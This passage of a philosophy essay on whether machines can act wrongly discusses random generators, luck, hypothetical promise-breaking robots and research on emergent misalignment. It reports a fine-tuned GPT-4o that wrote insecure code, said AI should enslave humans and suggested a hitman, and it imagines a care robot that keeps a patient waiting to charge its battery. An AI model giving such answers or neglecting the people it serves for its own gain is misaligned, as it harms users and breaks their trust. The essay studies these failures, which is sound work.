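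Matheson (2012), in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility and Machines*, replies that manipulation excuses people when it overrides something about them. A robber who forces John at gunpoint to empty a till overrides what John intends. "Strong" programming does the same by blocking an agent's attempts to reason differently. "Weak" programming only gives the agent its starting character, from which it can develop. This overrides nothing, because the agent had no earlier character. Matheson suspects that people who would excuse a weakly programmed agent are imagining an underlying soul that the programming suppresses.

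Some people who doubt that a robot can act wrongly may believe in souls, but the doubt doesn't require that belief. It seems unfair to blame someone for an act that someone else arranged in detail before she existed. The argument from design is therefore strong against blaming a robot whose makers wrote "finish charging before visits" into its program, and Mrs Novak should complain to the makers.

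The argument is much weaker against a machine that has learned its motives. Petra didn't choose her genes or her parents, and when she criticises her upbringing she uses standards she partly owes to it. If this doesn't excuse her, a similar history can't be enough to excuse a machine. Engineers can control a simple program far more precisely than parents can control a child, but they have much less control over what a system learns from millions of examples. Johnson says that a program that learns still learns as its programmers told it to. The programmers do decide how it learns, but it may end up with a preference that none of them intended or would have approved of.

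Whether a motive is the machine's own depends more on what the machine can do with it than on whether anyone intended it. Software faults are unintended too, so a lack of intent isn't enough. Suppose the robot has learned to prefer a full battery. It can explain why Mrs Novak is counting on it, and it would leave the charger at once if she fell, but today it stays on the charger and lets her wait. This robot behaves as Petra does in the café, and its makers' choices explain its behaviour no better than her parents' choices explain hers. If the robot also understands the reason it is ignoring, it is hard to say what it lacks, unless an agent has to feel something before it can want anything.

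## Why a random generator does not supply that capacity

One argument says that no program could ever let Mrs Novak down as Petra does in the café, because a machine can only follow its instructions or behave at random. It goes like this:

1. A machine that runs a correct moral algorithm never acts wrongly.
2. A moral agent must be able to act wrongly.
3. The only way to make the machine depart from the algorithm is to add a random generator.
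4. Random departures are not wrongful acts.
5. So no algorithm makes a moral agent.

A random generator is a device or program whose outputs follow or imitate a chance distribution, independently of any reasons for acting. Premise 1 is true almost by definition, if we leave aside flat batteries and false information, which cause failures but not wrongdoing. Premise 2 is doubtful, since Wolf's view leaves room for a moral agent that could only do right. For people who accept premise 2 anyway, the argument depends on premises 3 and 4. Premise 4 is nearly right, but premise 3 is false.

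### The robot with the globe

Selmer Bringsjord made a similar argument using a robot called PERI, which Sullins describes in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*. PERI either holds on to a globe, which represents doing something good, or drops it, which represents doing something bad. A program written by people determines which it does. PERI could surprise its programmers only if they added a random factor, but then that factor would determine what PERI did, so PERI still wouldn't have chosen freely. Bringsjord concludes that robots can never be moral agents.

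Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's beliefs and desires, so if Bringsjord were right, people wouldn't be moral agents either. This is a good reply to the complaint that PERI only does what its program makes it do, but it doesn't address the remark about the random factor, which seems correct. If a coin flip inside PERI's arm determined when the globe fell, PERI would be no freer than before.

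Simon, in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, adds that the programmers would have chosen to include the random factor. That choice matters for blame because anyone who knowingly installs a device that makes a care robot skip one visit in ten has wronged the patients, whichever visits it skips.

### Pseudo-random and physical generators

Most programs that need random numbers use a pseudo-random generator, which is an ordinary algorithm. A very small one starts from a number below 16, called the seed, and keeps applying the formula

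$$x_{n+1} = (5x_n + 3) \bmod 16,$$

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then 7 again. A robot could skip a visit whenever the number was 0. The list looks haphazard, but a clerk could produce it by rote, and the same seed always gives the same list. The generators in everyday use take far longer to repeat themselves.

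A physical generator measures something unpredictable, such as electrical noise in a circuit or the moment when a radioactive atom decays. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines in advance when the atom will decay. So a robot with such a generator does things that no algorithm determines, whereas a robot with a pseudo-random generator is still running an algorithm, only a longer one.

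This openness does not make the second robot more like a free agent. Suppose both robots fail to visit Mrs Novak at noon, one because its formula gave a 0 and the other because an atom decayed at 11:59. Neither event had anything to do with her, the promise or anything the robot was trying to achieve, so she has the same complaint in both cases, against whoever installed the generator.

A physical random generator doesn't help with the claim about verdicts either. In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a machine that flips a fair coin can reliably compute only functions that some machine without a coin can also compute.

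### Hume and the problem of luck

David Hume gave the classic argument that random acts deserve no blame. He said that an act is over in a moment, and that we blame a person for it only because it comes from something lasting in her, such as her character. This is why we blame people less for hasty acts than for planned ones, and why we can forgive people who sincerely repent, which shows that their character has changed. If an act came from nothing in the person, she would be as innocent after it as before, even if the act was terrible.

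Some philosophers think that a free choice must be undetermined, meaning that nothing before the choice settles its outcome. Hume's point is also a problem for their view, in a form that philosophers now call the luck objection. Peter van Inwagen imagines Alice deciding whether to lie and then telling the truth. God resets the universe to exactly how it was a minute earlier and lets it run again, a thousand times. If her choice is undetermined, Alice may lie in about half of the replays. Her character, her reasons and the effort she has put into thinking are the same each time, so whether she lies seems to be a matter of luck.

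Robert Kane replies with the case of a businesswoman who sees a mugging in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting, and nothing determines which desire she will act on. Kane thinks she is responsible either way, because she acts for a reason of her own and succeeds in something she was trying to do. This is not fully satisfying, since nothing explains why she acted on one reason rather than the other. But even if Kane is right, she is responsible because she had a reason for each choice. A random generator that makes a robot skip visits introduces chance without giving the robot such reasons.

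Premise 4 needs a qualification. Suppose Petra tosses a coin in the café to decide whether to keep her promise. If it lands tails and she stays, the result is random, but she has done wrong by letting a coin decide. Arguably she has done wrong even if it lands heads and she goes. So a random departure can be part of a wrongful act if the agent has decided, for no good reason, to leave the matter to chance. But an agent who can make that decision could already act wrongly without the coin.

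### Three machines and a thousand promises

Three hypothetical machines each make 1,000 promises, all of which they ought to keep. In 100 cases, the machine's battery is low, and it would benefit from charging instead of keeping the promise. Machine A keeps every promise. Machine B uses a random generator to break each one with probability 0.1. Machine C breaks exactly the 100 promises it would benefit from breaking.

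| Machine | Broken where breaking pays (of 100) | Broken where it doesn't (of 900) | Total broken | Information about the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | about 10 | about 90 | about 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.47 bits per promise |

Anyone who only counted broken promises could hardly tell B from C, since B's total will usually be between about 80 and 120. The difference is in how much a broken promise reveals about whether breaking it paid. Information theory measures this as

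$$I=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where x is whether breaking pays and y is whether the machine breaks the promise. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if x and y were unrelated. For B they are unrelated, so the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0 and the information is 0. (In a real run of 1,000 promises, coincidence would add a little, on average less than 0.001 bits.)

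C produces only two combinations. With probability 0.1, breaking pays and C breaks the promise. With probability 0.9, it doesn't pay and C keeps the promise. So

$$I_C = 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.1\times 0.1}+0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.9\times 0.9}\approx 0.332+0.137=0.469.$$

No machine could reveal more about these payoffs than C does, because anyone who knows whether C kept a promise knows whether breaking it would have been advantageous. Over 1,000 promises, C's choices give about 469 bits of information about the payoffs. The chance that B would break exactly the same promises as C is about 1 in 2⁴⁶⁹, or 1 in 10¹⁴¹.

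However, information about the payoff doesn't prove that a machine has a motive. Suppose another machine overheats and misses its visits on hot days, which also drain its battery. Its failures carry information about the payoff, but the payoff doesn't influence them. One could test for that influence, much as List tests for causal control, by keeping the battery full on a hot day and seeing whether the machine came. C would come, but the overheated machine would still stay away.

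### What C has and what it lacks

C is easy to program:

```
if gain_from_breaking > 0: break_promise()
else: keep_promise()
```

These lines contain no random generator, and they make C act 100 times in a way it ought not to. A program can therefore compute a rival motive, or at least something that functions as one, so premise 3 is false.

A version of C can be built that runs a correct moral algorithm and still departs from it. One part runs the moral algorithm and each time reports that the machine ought to keep its promise. The other part computes the gain from breaking the promise and decides whether to act on the report. The whole machine still runs an algorithm, and it acts against the correct verdict 100 times. This answers an objection that a defender of the argument could raise, that C isn't departing from a correct moral algorithm because it never ran one. So even if a moral agent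 must be able to act wrongly, it follows only that an algorithm which always makes the machine *do* the right thing is not enough for moral agency, and some other algorithm might be enough.

C still doesn't do wrong in the way Petra does. It has a very simple motive, which controls what it does. It is less clear whether it has alternatives, because List wouldn't treat anything this simple as an agent. Most obviously, it doesn't grasp the reason against breaking the promise, because nothing in its two lines of code represents the person who is waiting. Even the two-part version would break a promise to bring insulin as readily as a promise to bring a newspaper, if doing so gave it 1% more charge.

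The robot that keeps Mrs Novak waiting, but would leave its charger at once if she fell, is more like Petra, and its behaviour seems possible to program. That would satisfy Sullins, who attributes intention when behaviour is so complex that we have to explain it by an apparent intention to do good or harm. Véliz would say that nothing matters to the machine unless it can feel, and a random generator makes no difference to their disagreement.

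### When it is right to toss a coin

Acting at random is sometimes the right thing to do. In 1841 the ship *William Brown* sank, and the crew of an overloaded lifeboat threw passengers overboard to keep it afloat. When one of the crew stood trial, the judge said the crew should have drawn lots to decide whom to sacrifice. If several people have equal claims to something they can't share, a lottery respects those claims equally by giving each person the same chance. Whoever holds the lottery has a good reason to choose this way, but that reason doesn't favor any particular result.

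A correct moral algorithm could contain a random generator. If two patients need the last dose of a drug equally badly, the right instruction may be to draw a number, and a machine that drew one would be following its algorithm. The kind of generator can matter, because an official who knows the seed of a pseudo-random generator can work out the winning number in advance and give it to a friend.

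People also sometimes choose to toss a coin when the claims are unequal. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, given the patients' ages, how much they drank and how many young dependents they had. Each participant answered 15 such questions. One group of 62 people could let a coin decide, and they did in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. Another group of 60 had to choose a patient.

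If people chose the coin only when the patients seemed equally deserving, those answers should split evenly without the coin, giving the more popular patient in each pair about 77% of the choices. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient got 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the people who chose the coin would have picked the more popular patient if forced to choose. Many of them apparently had a preference and didn't want to act on it. McElfresh and colleagues mention possible reasons, including that neither option seems good enough, that each patient has something in their favour, and that people don't want to "play god".

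Many philosophers accept coin-tossing when the options are equally good, although Chang objects to it when they are on a par. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that it can also be acceptable when the options are unequal, but their experiment shows only that people often do this, not that they should. A doctor who tosses a coin between a patient who will die tonight and one who could wait a year has made a bad decision and is responsible for it.

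### Dice inside language models

Language models routinely use random generators. At each step, the model gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, and a generator draws one of them. A setting called temperature determines how strongly the draw favours the more likely words. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a language model controls the care robot. At temperature 1, it gives "go" a probability of 0.9 and "stay" a probability of 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "stay" falls to about 0.01, and at temperature 2 it rises to 0.25.

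This differs from machine B, though it looks the same at temperature 1, because a model's probabilities depend on the text it has been processing, which may include reasons to go or stay. Suppose the battery is low for one promise in ten, and the probability of "stay" is 0.55 when it is low and 0.05 otherwise. The robot then breaks 10% of its promises overall, like B and C, and the breaches carry about 0.11 bits of information about the payoff, roughly a quarter of what C's carry. A generator makes each draw, but a low battery makes "stay" more likely. Human wrongdoing is probably more like this than like C, since people don't give in to every temptation.

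Researchers can run van Inwagen's replay thought experiment on a language model by giving it the same question a thousand times and seeing whether its failures have anything in common.

### Trained on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described a case of failures that do. They fine-tuned (further trained) the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, with answers containing security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and weren't told about. According to a Spanish news report, laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. That was predictable, but it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband.

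Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

In one control condition, models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so extra training on code was not enough to cause the effect. In another, models learned from insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) prints a typical pair of requests. Both users want a profile form where people can enter a short biography and a location, but one explains that the form is for testing a security scanner. Models trained on requests with such explanations gave normal answers to the unrelated questions.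 The spread of misalignment to other topics therefore seemed to depend on the apparent intention behind the code, and not just on its flaws.

Later studies make this contrast less clear. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 does become misaligned after training on the legitimate requests, but shows it only when a question contains cues from the training, such as a statement that the task is for educational purposes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried both kinds of training on a smaller model. The first step of training pushed it slightly further towards misalignment when the insecure code came without an explanation than when it came with one. But after full training, 1.8 to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had been trained without explanations and 4.5 to 8.0% if it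 had been trained with them, the opposite of what one would expect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large.

Where the effect does occur, the random generator doesn't cause it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) made their models always choose the most likely next word, which removed the randomness, and still got malicious answers. They could also predict which questions would get the most malicious ones. The closer a question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representations, the more malicious the answer tended to be after training. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Before training it was about −0.07.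 These figures come from each model's best-performing internal layer, but the pattern held across many layers.

Researchers disagree about why the failures take the direction they do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made fine-tuned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces similar patterns in other models back to web texts about villains and domination. Li and colleagues doubt that the model takes on an evil character. When they instead prompted models to play such a character, the malice of the answers did not depend on distance from the training data.

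Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that a failure can be systematic without a motive like C's. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The model's failures therefore carry information about whether a prompt mentions fish, but a mention of fish gives the model nothing to gain by misbehaving.

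### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is consistent. They usually put each question to the same model at least 30 times and then split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. If a kept promise counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the right answer is always 1. Machine B's average is 0.9 for every promise, so its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Machine C always gives 0 for 100 of the promises and 1 for the other 900. Its squared bias is 1 for the first group and 0 for the rest, or 0.1 on average, and its variance is 0.

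| Machine | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | none to divide |
| B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0% |

Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of the formula designed for probabilities, but they got similar results with other versions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy.

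Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because the models they tested date from 2025 and have successors, and because researchers can measure bias only where there is a clear right answer. We can therefore infer little from the study about what models will pursue when nobody has defined the right outcome.

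The split is useful to engineers because averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If B drew five times for each promise and followed the majority, it would break fewer than 1% of its promises instead of 10%. C would break the same 100 promises no matter how many times it was asked. But averaging works only for decisions that a machine can repeat before it acts.

A failure can have high variance and still have a consistent direction. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to a question 20% of the time. By the same arithmetic, its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, so 80% of the error is variance. Yet all the misaligned answers might recommend cruelty. The "hot mess" result and emergent misalignment can therefore both apply to the same model.

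### Consistent failures and blame

Consistency is also weak evidence of responsibility. Kitchen scales that always read 50 grams too high have a bias and no variance, and nobody blames them. If Petra misread the same timetable every week, she would be consistently late by mistake. But a man who drives home drunk every Friday deserves blame for it, although the Friday on which he hits someone is largely a matter of chance.

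Emergent misalignment produces answers that resemble what a malicious person would say, so it looks more like wrongdoing than B's broken promises or the scales' error. But researchers chose the data that caused it, and Wang and colleagues removed it with a few hundred harmless examples. This is closer to someone secretly manipulating Petra's brain than to an upbringing, so there is good reason to blame whoever chose the data, if they knew or should have known its effect.

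It would be more informative to know whether the model has any grasp of the reason against its advice, and whether a stronger reason would stop it from giving that advice. Counting misaligned answers or splitting errors into bias and variance doesn't show this. An actor who plays a poisoner recommends poison every night, with no variance, but the recommendation isn't his own. A fine-tuned model that recommends a hitman might similarly be continuing a villain's lines, though the user who asked about her husband may not know that the advice is a villain's.
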